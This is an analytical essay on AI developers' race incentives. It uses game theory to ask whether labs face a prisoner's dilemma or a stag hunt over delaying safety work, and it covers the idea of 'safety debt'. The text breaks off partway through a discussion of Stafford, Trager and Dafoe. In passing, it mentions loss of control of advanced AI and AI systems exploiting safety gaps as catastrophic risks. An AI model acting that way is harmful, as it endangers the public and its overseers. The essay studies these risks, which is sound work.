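# The prisoner's dilemma among AI developers and the case for putting off safety work

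## The argument for putting off safety work

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build the most capable AI systems and compete over each release. Their safety work consists of testing, alignment research (the attempt to make a system pursue the goals its developers intend), security, monitoring, and safeguards against misuse. This work lowers the chance that a system causes serious harm, but it takes time, so a company that finishes it before a release will often release later than one that doesn't.

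The conflict is sharpest when a release is close. Suppose a developer has finished training a model that does well on every commercial measure, but the testers are only halfway through their tests and the engineers haven't built the system to monitor for dangerous use. The developer learns that a rival, whose safety work is no further along, will release a comparable model within weeks. The developer can delay its release until the safety work is done, or release now and finish the work afterwards.

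The case for releasing now goes like this:

1. Being first is valuable.
2. Safety work costs time, so finishing it first means releasing later.
3. Rivals will release their systems whatever this developer does.
4. If a rival's system causes a catastrophe, the harm falls on everyone, including the developer that waited.
5. So waiting costs the developer its position and prevents nothing.
6. So the developer should release now and do the safety work later.

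Even a developer who worries a great deal about catastrophe could accept every step of this argument, and would then release its system with regret.

Economists call the extra value of getting somewhere before one's rivals a first-mover advantage. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, lists influence over standards, access to new markets, geopolitical leverage and military advantage as benefits of being first. The players in the study are countries, though, and military advantage means less to a company, which mostly stands to gain customers, investment and staff. In the RAND model, the runner-up still gains from adopting what the winner built, so the incentive to hurry depends on how much more first place is worth than second. For a company whose rivals can match its model within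 a few weeks, that difference may be rather small.

Two of the steps also depend on premises that the list leaves out. "Prevents nothing" follows only if a second risky system adds no danger beyond that of the first. If each system brings its own chance of an accident, a developer that holds back removes its own share of the danger even if its rivals carry on. "Do the safety work later" follows only if the pressure to delay eventually eases. By the time the developer has caught up on safety work for this model, it will probably have another model ready and another rival close behind, and the same premises will apply. A developer that accepts the argument once needs a reason why it won't accept it every time.

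### The prisoner's dilemma

Most people who discuss this situation describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, a problem from game theory, which is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In the standard story, police have arrested two suspects for robbing a bank and hold them in separate cells, and a prosecutor makes each the same offer. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor has to settle for token sentences on a firearms charge.

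Each suspect cares only about their own sentence. If the other stays silent, confessing is better because the suspect goes free instead of serving a token sentence. If the other confesses, confessing is still better because it brings early parole instead of the long sentence. Confessing is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning a choice that is best for a player whatever the others do. Both suspects confess, and both end up worse off than if they had stayed silent.

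Game theorists call staying silent "cooperating" (with the accomplice) and confessing "defecting". When both suspects defect, they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing only their own choice. Both suspects would do better if they both stayed silent, but that isn't an equilibrium, because either could gain by confessing.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) recounts, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked on military strategy at RAND, had two colleagues play a game with these payoffs a hundred times in a row in early 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the prison story soon afterward, for an audience of psychologists at Stanford. The name first appeared in print in a 1957 book by Luce and Raiffa, though many accounts credit it to Tucker. Flood and Dresher's two players didn't defect every time, although the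 equilibrium was to do so. John Nash, after whom the equilibrium is named, replied that a hundred rounds between the same people are a different game from a single round, because a player can punish a defection in a later round. His reply also matters for AI developers, who face each other again with each release.

To apply the game to developers, let cooperating stand for finishing the safety work before release and defecting for releasing without it. Each developer then faces four possible results, which textbooks label with letters:

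- T, the temptation: it releases early while its rival waits.
- R, the reward: both wait and finish the work.
- P, the punishment: both release early.
- S, the sucker's payoff: it waits while its rival releases early.

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when each developer ranks these T > R > P > S. Other rankings produce different games. If developers prefer R to T but still prefer P to S, each will wait if it can count on the other to wait. This is a coordination game, often called a stag hunt after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together. It has two equilibria, one in which everybody waits and one in which everybody races, and both players prefer the first. If defecting is dominant, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but developers prefer P to R because they would rather race than have everyone slow down, the game is a deadlock. The players in a deadlock get what they want, so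 there is no dilemma between them, although outsiders may feel differently about the outcome.

The numbered argument does little to establish which of these games the developers are in. In a true prisoner's dilemma, a developer does not need to forecast that its rivals will release anyway, because defecting is best whatever they do, and it can see this from its own payoffs alone. The forecast matters in a stag hunt, where racing makes sense only for a developer that expects the others to race. That expectation can also be self-fulfilling, since each developer races because it expects the rest to, and each can then cite the others' racing as proof that it was right. A developer that justifies an early release by pointing to its rivals has shown that it prefers P (racing when the others race) to S (holding back when they race), but not whether it prefers T (racing when they hold back) to R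 (holding back when they do).

### What developers have said

People in the industry reasoned this way openly in 2026. In February Anthropic rewrote its policy for managing catastrophic risks. The earlier version had committed the company to bring the risks of its own models down to acceptable levels whether or not other developers did the same. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a "collective action problem" as the reason for the change. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, Anthropic wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME magazine, as quoted by PC Gamer, that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had voiced similar concerns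 and had suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

Anthropic's version is stronger than the numbered argument in one respect. The company claims that a responsible developer that falls behind also loses its ability to do safety research, so a lone pause could leave the world less safe than no pause. Its version is weaker in other respects. Anthropic conceded that the situation it described "has not yet arisen", which makes the passage a forecast. It also did not conclude that it may drop safety work whenever a rival moves. Its policy still lists measures it expects to carry out regardless of what others do, and commitments that apply when it can be confident that other relevant developers are meeting the same standard. Taken at face value, those commitments mean that Anthropic would wait if the others waited, as a player in a stag hunt would.

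Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told journalists in July that pacing AI development was "in everyone's interest". By then, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asks the US government to support an international effort to do so. If Altman and the signatories mean it, they prefer R to P, and the game is not a deadlock. But a chief executive risks very little by saying that everyone should slow down, particularly when he expects that not everyone will. The employees' signatures may be somewhat better evidence of sincerity, since many of them presumably hold shares that could lose value in a slowdown.

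Not everyone in the industry accepts the conclusion. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Two days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he was leaving Anthropic and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", as quoted in Kim's *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*.

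### Safety debt

All of these statements concern whether to hold back, and there is little in them about the last step of the argument, the promise to do the work later. Software engineers have a useful comparison for that step.

*The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (Cunningham, 1992) describes what engineers now call technical debt. Ward Cunningham's team had built a program for managing portfolios of short-term securities, rewriting parts of it many times. "Shipping first time code is like going into debt", he wrote. He thought a little debt speeds up development, provided that the team pays it back promptly with a rewrite. Until then, every minute that programmers spend on code that isn't quite right counts as interest, and enough unpaid debt can bring a whole engineering organisation to a standstill.

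Cunningham also defended the practice, though people usually quote him as a warning. He saw the alternative as working out a program in full detail before writing any of it, which he compared to paying the whole price up front. In a competitive market he preferred to release early and rewrite later, which he compared to borrowing. A developer that wants to release now and fix things later can therefore cite a respectable precedent, but only if it meets his conditions that the fixes come soon and be manageable. Cunningham's team could manage its rewrites because it had built the program out of modules that programmers could replace without reworking the rest.

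Safety debt, the corresponding idea for AI, is safety work that a system's capabilities already require but its developer has put off. The risk continues until the developer does the work. A missing safeguard counts as debt only if the system's capabilities require it. For example, a model that can't answer chemistry questions needs no filter for questions about nerve agents, so leaving the filter out creates no debt. If the next version can answer them, the debt begins the day the developer starts using that version without the filter, even if nobody has cut any planned work.

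| | Technical debt | Safety debt |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Code that works but needs a rewrite | Tests, security, monitoring and safeguards that the system needs and lacks |
| Interest | Extra effort on every later change to the program | The risk of serious harm for as long as the gap stays open, and extra work once other products depend on the system |
| Repayment | The rewrite | The missing work, including retraining or withdrawing the system if it turns out to need that |

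Technical debt differs from postponed safety work in who bears the consequences. Cunningham's colleagues took shortcuts that later slowed their own work. If an AI system helps someone carry out an attack, most of the victims will be people who had no say in when the system was released. A developer that can pass the harm on to strangers will put off more safety work than is good for everyone taken together, even if it calculates its own gains and losses perfectly.

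Safety debt also differs from technical debt in its timing. Technical debt causes small problems every day, and programmers complain about them. Safety debt may cause no problems for a long time and then do all its harm at once. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1 per cent chance of a serious accident in each month that the work stays undone. A developer would have about an 89 per cent chance of getting through a whole year without an accident, and could then easily conclude that putting off the work had done no harm. Some harms would also leave nobody able to make up for the delay.

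An AI developer that puts off safety work may not know how to do it later, or how much there will be to do, whereas a programmer who postpones a rewrite generally knows how to write the better version. *Position: We Must Proactively Address AI Safety Debt* (2026), a paper listed by the machine-learning conference ICLR, points out that closing a safety gap may mean solving an open scientific problem, and that adversaries, or AI systems themselves, may exploit the gap in the meantime. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it cannot yet give highly specific detail about the measures the most capable systems will need.

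Writers still use the term loosely. *Position* defines AI safety debt as the cost of closing the accumulated gaps between the safety approach a system has and the one it needs. This is close to the definition above, which counts the work itself rather than its cost. The paper argues that this debt is "accumulating rapidly" in the most advanced systems and proposes that developers keep a register of each gap, along with the evidence and decisions behind it. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) reviews engineering liabilities in AI-based software generally and sorts them under 6 safety hazards and 12 security vulnerabilities. A company could have plenty of debt in this broader sense even if it had no competitors. Readers therefore need to know which meaning a writer has in mind when they see a claim that a developer has "safety debt".

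The argument for putting off safety work, then, combines a claim about rivals with a claim about borrowing. Whether it holds depends on the answers to these questions:

1. Do the payoffs really make a prisoner's dilemma, or would developers wait if they could count on one another?
2. When rivals go ahead anyway, does one developer's restraint still lower the risk?
3. How fast does safety debt grow, and does a point come after which paying it down is no longer worthwhile?
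4. Can one developer's slowdown bring its rivals along?
5. Do people, and language models, behave in simulated races as the theory predicts?
6. What have developers committed themselves to in writing, and which of those commitments may they drop because of a rival?
7. What did they do when safety work and a release date came into conflict?
8. Which rules or agreements would change the incentives enough that a developer could afford to wait?

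## Writing the choice as a payoff table

Whether AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma depends on how each of them ranks T, R, P and S. Explaining where each payoff comes from is more useful than just asserting a ranking, and in the RAND study Abraham and colleagues explain the payoffs with only four quantities.

The game has two players, who each choose once, at the same time, without knowing the other's choice. Each can be "careful", which here means developing AI at its normal pace, or accelerate by moving resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one of them will be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. The same table can describe an ordinary release if "first" means first to market with a new level of capability.

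The four quantities are:

- A, the payoff from being first.
- B, the payoff from being second, which comes from adopting what the winner built.
- x, the chance that a careful player is first against an accelerating one. It lies between 0 and 0.5. If both players make the same choice, each has a chance of 0.5.
- c, the harm that each player suffers if anyone accelerates. It is the same whether one player accelerates or both do.

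Each payoff is an average of A and B, weighted by the player's chances of coming first and second, minus c if anyone has accelerated. A developer's own payoffs are therefore:

| | Rival is careful | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is careful** | R = 0.5A + 0.5B | S = xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| **Developer accelerates** | T = (1 − x)A + xB − c | P = 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

With the invented values A = 100, B = 20, x = 0.25 and c = 12, two careful developers each have an even chance of 100 or 20, which averages 60. A developer that accelerates against a careful rival has a 75 per cent chance of 100 and a 25 per cent chance of 20, which averages 80, or 68 after subtracting the harm. Its careful rival has the reverse chances, which average 40, or 28 after subtracting the harm. If both accelerate, each again has an even chance and averages 60, but the harm reduces this to 48.

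| c = 12 | Rival is careful | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is careful** | 60 | 28 |
| **Developer accelerates** | 68 | 48 |

Accelerating gives the higher payoff in both columns (68 versus 60, and 48 versus 28), yet both developers would prefer 60 each to 48 each, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose instead that the harm is 30 and nothing else changes:

| c = 30 | Rival is careful | Rival accelerates |
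|---|---|---|
| **Developer is careful** | 60 | 10 |
| **Developer accelerates** | 50 | 30 |

The developer now does better by being careful if its rival is careful, but it still does better by accelerating if its rival accelerates. Both developers being careful and both accelerating are therefore equilibria, which makes this a coordination game.

### The test

There is a quicker way to classify the game than filling in the whole table. A developer that accelerates against a careful rival raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, an increase of 0.5 − x. Being first rather than second is worth A − B. Its gain from accelerating is therefore (0.5 − x)(A − B), and in return it suffers the harm c, which nobody would have suffered otherwise. So the game is a prisoner's dilemma if

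(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a coordination game if the left-hand side is smaller than c. In the example the left-hand side is 0.25 × 80 = 20, which is more than 12 and less than 30.

If the rival accelerates, however, the developer suffers c whatever it does, so c doesn't affect the comparison. Accelerating raises its chance of being first from x to 0.5, which is again worth 20, and this is its full gain in both tables (48 instead of 28, and 30 instead of 10). Abraham and colleagues report that in all the games they analysed, a country wants to accelerate if it believes that its rival will. In the one-shot game this follows directly from their assumptions, under which one player's haste does as much harm as two players'.

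Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds a theory of the race on this cancellation. Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given, on the grounds that the race is already under way, and assumes that whoever comes second gets almost nothing. Under these assumptions, no shared catastrophe is large enough to deter a developer from accelerating. With c = 100 in the running example, a developer facing an accelerating rival gets −40 if it accelerates and −60 if it doesn't, so it accelerates even though its payoff is negative. Tan calls the range of conditions in which this happens the "suicide region" and finds that it widens as the potential catastrophe gets worse.

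That conclusion holds only if the rival is certain to accelerate. If there is some chance that the rival will be careful, the size of the harm matters again. A developer does better by being careful when the probability that its rival will be careful is greater than (0.5 − x)(A − B) divided by c. With c = 30, that probability must be above two-thirds. With c = 200, it only has to be above 10 per cent. With c = 12, the formula gives a number above 1, so accelerating is better even if the rival is certain to be careful, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. In a coordination game, a developer can therefore have a good reason to race if it thinks its rival is unlikely to be careful, but evidence about the rival could change that.

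### Companies instead of countries

The players in RAND's game are countries, and Abraham and colleagues assume that countries guide what their companies do. If the players are companies instead, the algebra stays the same but the quantities change, and c probably changes most.

In the table, c is the harm to the player, which for a company can be far smaller than the harm to everyone. Suppose that acceleration brings a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe. A company can't lose more than everything it has, so if that is worth 120, its c is 12. A government that also counts the harm to its citizens might put the loss at 300, which makes its c 30. The company would then be in a prisoner's dilemma and the government in a coordination game, even if they agreed about A, B, x and the probability of disaster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models competing AI companies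 and also leaves out losses beyond their own stakes. In Gan's model, each company also bears only part of the risk that its own speed adds. Companies are therefore more likely than countries to face a prisoner's dilemma over the same technology, unless liability law or the founders' own fear of catastrophe raises their c.

Companies may also disagree about the numbers, whereas RAND's countries share one assessment of the benefits and risks. Suppose one company believes c is 30 and its rival believes it is 12. The rival accelerates whatever the other company does. If the more worried company knows this, it accelerates too, since 30 is better than 10. One developer with a low estimate of the danger is therefore enough to start a race between two. A company may be telling the truth when it says "We would wait, but they won't," even if the same claim would be false coming from its rival.

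### When safety work helps the product, or copying is cheap

Either of the two factors on the left-hand side of the test can shrink enough to change the game. The table below keeps c at 12 and changes one number at a time from the original example.

| Change | Gain from accelerating, before harm | Game |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| x rises from 0.25 to 0.40 | 8 | Coordination game |
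| x rises from 0.25 to 0.60 | −8 | Being careful is dominant |
| B rises from 20 to 70 | 7.5 | Coordination game |

The higher x is, the less a developer reduces its chance of leading by taking care. x could be higher if safety work also made the product better, for example because customers want a system that reliably follows their instructions. It could also be higher if haste backfired, and Abraham and colleagues mention that minor accidents might cause a public backlash that stalls development. They consider an x above 0.5 unrealistic for AGI. It is more plausible for an ordinary product, but only some safety work helps to sell one. A filter that blocks questions about nerve agents will attract hardly any customers, so a developer could willingly do the safety work that customers notice and still face a dilemma over the rest.

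A higher B means second place is worth more. If rivals can copy a new system cheaply, the developer that waited can soon sell something similar, and its payoff against an accelerating rival rises from 28 to 65.5. It would still have done better by accelerating, but only by 7.5. Gan considers the extreme case, in which every company immediately publishes its findings about capabilities. No company can then get ahead, each bears all the risk its research adds, and they slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Real companies publish late and keep some research private, as Gan points out, so copying will usually weaken the incentive to race without removing it.

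If being second is better than being first (B > A), the gain from accelerating is negative and each player prefers to be careful. Abraham and colleagues list this second-mover advantage among the possibilities their main analysis leaves out.

### Deadlock

The running example can't produce a deadlock, in which both players would prefer that both accelerate than that both be careful. The payoff when both accelerate is exactly c lower than when both are careful, so a deadlock would require c to be negative. Abraham and colleagues call that implausible, because it would mean that uncontrolled AGI benefited both countries.

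For companies it is easier to imagine. RAND's four quantities give a player nothing for getting the technology sooner, as opposed to getting it before its rival. Suppose that any acceleration brings the whole market forward and that this is worth 15 to each company. Subtracting the harm of 12 leaves each with a net benefit of 3, which amounts to c = −3. The payoffs become:

| c = −3 | Rival is careful | Rival accelerates |
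|---|---|---|
| **Developer is careful** | 60 | 43 |
| **Developer accelerates** | 83 | 63 |

An agreement to be careful would now leave each company with 60 instead of 63, so neither has a reason to want one, however much outsiders stand to lose. Better communication or more trust between the companies would not help. Someone would have to change the payoffs, for instance by making the companies pay for harm to outsiders.

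A designer can also build a deadlock into a model almost without noticing. In the race game of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a player earns 2.4 in a round for being unsafe alone, 2 if both players are unsafe, 1 if both are safe and 0.6 for being safe alone. Each round on its own is a deadlock, as the paper acknowledges. The dilemma appears only over the whole game, because unsafe play builds up a private risk of losing everything. If that risk can rise above about 13 per cent, two players who are always safe expect to earn more overall than two who are always unsafe.

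### The dispute over the payoffs

Writers who agree on the definitions still disagree about which game AI developers are playing. Most of them are concerned with countries racing to build AGI or superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Young (2025) writes in *Who's Driving?* that AGI development may become a prisoner's dilemma if nobody intervenes. Katzke and Futerman (2025) reply in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is dangerous enough to be a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt.

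In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) show how one might argue from the first position to the second. They start with the payoffs they think supporters of racing have in mind, then revise them argument by argument. They ask readers to take seriously only the ranking of the payoffs, not their exact values.

| Argument | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
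| A race raises several separate catastrophic risks | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Winning may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Borderline |
| Cooperation brings further benefits | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Stag hunt |

The catastrophic risks in the second row include misuse, loss of control and nuclear instability. They don't change the game, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum subtract them only when both sides race. If a lone racer also endangers itself, as their own arguments suggest, T should fall too, and they could have reached a stag hunt sooner. For the third row, they argue that a leader may not get far enough ahead to dominate anyone, since rivals can steal its models, train their own on its outputs, or sabotage it. The last row, which depends most on hope, raises R because states that cooperate could reduce the dangers together. But they would need ways to verify and enforce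 an agreement, and it is doubtful whether its benefits should count before anyone knows how to get one.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, replaces the argument by stages with a formula. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get 0. If someone builds it, the winner loses control of it with probability p, which is a catastrophe for both sides. Otherwise the winner gets W and the loser suffers an equal loss. If D is the size of the catastrophe, a side that builds alone can expect (1 − p)W − pD. Holding back is better, provided that the other side does too, when this is negative, which happens when

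p > W / (W + D).

If catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, p must exceed 50 per cent for the game to be a stag hunt. If catastrophe is 9 times as bad, the threshold is 10 per cent, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 per cent. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the probability at 10 per cent or more, according to the post. One reader objected in the comments that winning could be worth far more to the people who decide, because an AI that cures ageing could save their lives. That would raise W, and therefore the threshold.

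Others hold that losing the race is worse than the shared risk, and the post quotes two of them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country a few months behind on AGI could be behind permanently, which would make any treaty unstable. Hunter Ash, a commentator, contrasted AGI with nuclear weapons. A country can build nuclear weapons and deter others without using them, but safety advocates themselves hold that building AGI is the same act as using it. A country that holds back therefore has nothing to retaliate with if its rival builds AGI in secret and keeps control of it.

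The post answers that the size of the loss doesn't change which game is being played, and this is correct within its model. The threshold for p doesn't contain the loser's payoff, because nobody loses when nobody builds. But the size of the loss affects how much trust a player needs. Take W = 1, D = 9 and p = 20 per cent, which gives a stag hunt. If the loss is 1, a side should hold back when it is more than about 44 per cent confident that the other will. If the loss is 10, the required confidence rises to about 81 per cent. Aschenbrenner and Ash have a good argument that restraint is fragile, even if they haven't shown that each side would want to race against a rival it could trust.

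A heavy loss works differently in RAND's table. One player still comes second when both are careful, so if second place is a disaster, each faces a 50 per cent chance of it and has a reason to accelerate even against a careful rival. Abraham and colleagues assume that B is positive, but the arithmetic also works if it isn't. With c = 30, the running example is a coordination game when B is 20. If B is −60, the gain from accelerating doubles to 40 and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

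So the two sides disagree partly about what mutual restraint means. If it means that nobody builds the dangerous system, the fear of losing can't create a dilemma, though it can destroy trust. The fear can create a dilemma if restraint means that everybody finishes the safety work and then releases, because somebody still loses. The release decisions in this report are of the second kind, which favours Aschenbrenner and Ash. But the loss they describe is a country's permanent subjection to an enemy. A company that releases a model six weeks after its competitor loses some customers, and it can't justify haste by citing the stakes of a war.

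### Choosing numbers to fit

Someone who already believes in the dilemma can always find values of A, B, x and c that produce one. The most common mistake is to observe that developers are racing, infer that racing must be in their interest, and fill in the table accordingly. Katja Grace's *ai as a trojan horse race* (2026) separates what people do from what would benefit them. Grace imagines cities that hurry to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, although nobody knows whether a given horse holds treasure or soldiers. Their hurry is not evidence of what is inside. Similarly, a developer may be racing because it faces a prisoner's dilemma, because it distrusts its rivals in a stag hunt, or because it has misjudged its own interests.

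Reasoning backwards from behaviour is sometimes legitimate. Gan assumes that racing companies put half of their computing power into capability research, then fits the model's sensitivity to competition so that they choose exactly that share. This is a sensible way to explore how far competition could explain an assumed race, and Gan says the numbers are illustrative. But it isn't evidence that the companies' real payoffs favour racing.

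A more honest use of the table is to estimate A, B and x first and then report the value of c at which the answer changes. Past releases offer some evidence on what the first company earned, what the second earned, and how soon the second caught up. In the running example, the answer changes at c = 20, a quarter of the difference between first and second place. A developer that says it is trapped in a prisoner's dilemma is therefore claiming that the expected harm to it from an accelerated race is less than a quarter of what it would gain by coming first instead of second. That claim is hard to reconcile with a public warning that the same race might kill everyone, unless the developer thinks the chance is very small or the gain from coming first is enormous.

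## Does one developer's restraint still lower the risk?

The claim that restraint prevents nothing depends heavily on RAND's assumption that two careless developers do no more harm than one. If that assumption is wrong, restraint can lower the risk even when the rival is determined to go ahead.

The forecast about the rival may also be wrong. Albert Einstein, who had urged the US government to look into atomic weapons, later said that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" had he known that Germany would fail to build one. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), a study of how countries compete for dangerous technologies, quotes him. Whether a developer can change its rival's mind by holding back is a separate question. For now, it is fairer to the argument to suppose that the rival will release its system whatever happens.

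### When one careless release does all the harm

In the running example, one careless release lowers each developer's payoff by 12, and a second does no further harm. A developer facing a careless rival gets 48 by being careless too and 28 by being careful. Being careful therefore lowers its payoff by 20 and prevents no harm, so the argument holds here.

Dangerous information comes close to this pattern. Suppose that anyone can use a model to get instructions for making a particular weapon. Once one such model is on the market, a second that provides the same instructions probably adds little danger, and some developers' policies address this added, or marginal, risk. But a developer that would have released first still delays the danger by waiting. If it could release in March and its rival releases in May, waiting keeps the instructions off the market for two months. The rival's model must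 also be as capable, so a developer with the best model can't claim that a weaker one already poses the same danger.

### When each careless release adds its own harm

Suppose instead that each careless release harms each developer by a fixed amount, so that two careless releases do twice as much harm as one. The rest of the example stays the same. Before any harm, both developers average 60 if they make the same choice, while a lone accelerator averages 80 and its careful rival 40. If each careless release costs each developer 15, the payoffs are:

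| Harm of 15 per careless release | Rival is careful | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is careful** | 60 | 25 |
| **Developer accelerates** | 65 | 30 |

This is still a prisoner's dilemma. If each careless release costs each developer 25, it isn't:

| Harm of 25 per careless release | Rival is careful | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is careful** | 60 | 15 |
| **Developer accelerates** | 55 | 10 |

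Being careful is now the dominant strategy. Against a rival that is certain to be careless, the developer gets 15 by being careful, which is far less than 60 but more than the 10 it would get by being careless too.

Whatever its rival does, a developer that accelerates gains 20 in expectation and loses an amount equal to its own contribution to the harm. Its best choice therefore doesn't depend on what it expects the rival to do. This isn't a coordination game, so trust between the developers wouldn't change that choice. A developer that would lose less than 20 from its own release would go ahead even if the rival were careful, while one that would lose more can't excuse the release by pointing to its rival.

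Many real harms fall between these two patterns, because some catastrophes can happen only once. Suppose that each careless release has an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that would do 250 units of harm to each developer. One careless release then brings each developer an expected harm of 25. A second raises the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 19 per cent and adds another 22.5, so a developer facing a careless rival still does better by being careful. If each release has a 95 per cent chance, however, a second raises the total only to 99.75 per cent and adds about 12. Restraint achieves little when a careless rival's release is almost certain to cause a catastrophe anyway. At the 10 per cent that some industry leaders have mentioned, it prevents 22.5 of the 25 units of expected harm that the developer's own careless release would cause by itself.

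That calculation treats the two chances as independent, and they may not be. If both developers use the same training methods, and the danger depends on whether those methods have a hidden flaw, then either both systems are safe or both are dangerous. The second release would then add much less risk.

### When only the winner's care matters

Some researchers expect the first sufficiently powerful AI to determine everything that comes after it, for good or ill. If they are right, it makes no difference how careful the developers who lost the race were. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published in *AI & Society* in 2016, models such a race.

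Each team in the model has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that the AI works as intended. If that level is 0.25, there is a 75 per cent chance of a disaster that ruins everyone.

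A team gets 1 if it builds an AI that works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team builds one that works. Armstrong and colleagues call e the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that there are two teams and that each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level s. The laggard can win only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ, which would give it a payoff of just under s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. So it has no reason to overtake as long as

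s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, capped at 1.

If enmity is 0.8 and the lead is 0.2, the leader could take a fifth of the precautions needed for complete safety and still be level with a rival that took none. It chooses a safety level of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. At that level the laggard gets about 0.05 whether it overtakes or not. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the laggard would do better to overtake with a safety level of just under 0.3 than to stay behind and get 0.1. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity would let the leader raise its safety to 0.5.

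If the leader is more careful than this on principle, the effect depends on whether the laggard can see it and react. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that the laggard's equilibrium safety level is only 0.05 in this example. If the laggard has already committed to that level, a more careful leader loses the race, and the chance of disaster rises from 75 to 95 per cent. Anthropic has this situation in mind when it warns that the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

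But if the leader openly commits to complete safety before the laggard chooses, the laggard can win with safety just under 0.8 and has no reason to take more risk than that. The chance of disaster falls to about 20 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues don't work out this case, but it follows from their payoffs. The leader's payoff falls from 0.25 to 0.16, while outsiders are much safer. So even when only the winner's safety level affects the risk, a developer can lower that risk by holding back and losing, provided its rival responds by being more careful.

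#### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when teams differ in capability, under different assumptions about what the teams know. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster if enmity is 1 and capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
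| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can increase the risk in their model. The risk is always lowest when teams don't know where they stand, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would help. When enmity is high, the risk is often greatest when teams know everyone's capability, because a leader with a rival close behind has to drop most of its precautions.

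Emery-Xu and colleagues show that this last result depends on how much luck affects the race, whereas Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. When luck matters more, publishing everyone's capabilities tends to make the race safer than keeping them private, because teams that discover a wide gap compete less. In the missile race of the 1950s, the United States guessed wrong about the gap. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. When the Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

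In another version of their model, Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's care affect the risk too, reasoning that both sides run a series of dangerous tests during a technology race. This makes countries less careful. If the winner and loser contribute equally to safety, enmity is 0.8 and neither country knows its capability, each chooses 60 per cent of the safety it would choose if only the winner's care mattered (unless that level was already at its maximum). A country that cuts corners and wins now suffers only half the consequences of its own carelessness. It also suffers some of them when it loses, but it cares less about those because a rival's successful technology is worth little to it.

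### Leaders and laggards

Teams in these models choose a safety level once, but real developers can wait, learn and decide again. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper on races between countries, adds this possibility. In each period, a country can wait to understand the technology better, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version gives it a better chance of winning, but also a greater chance of causing a disaster for both countries.

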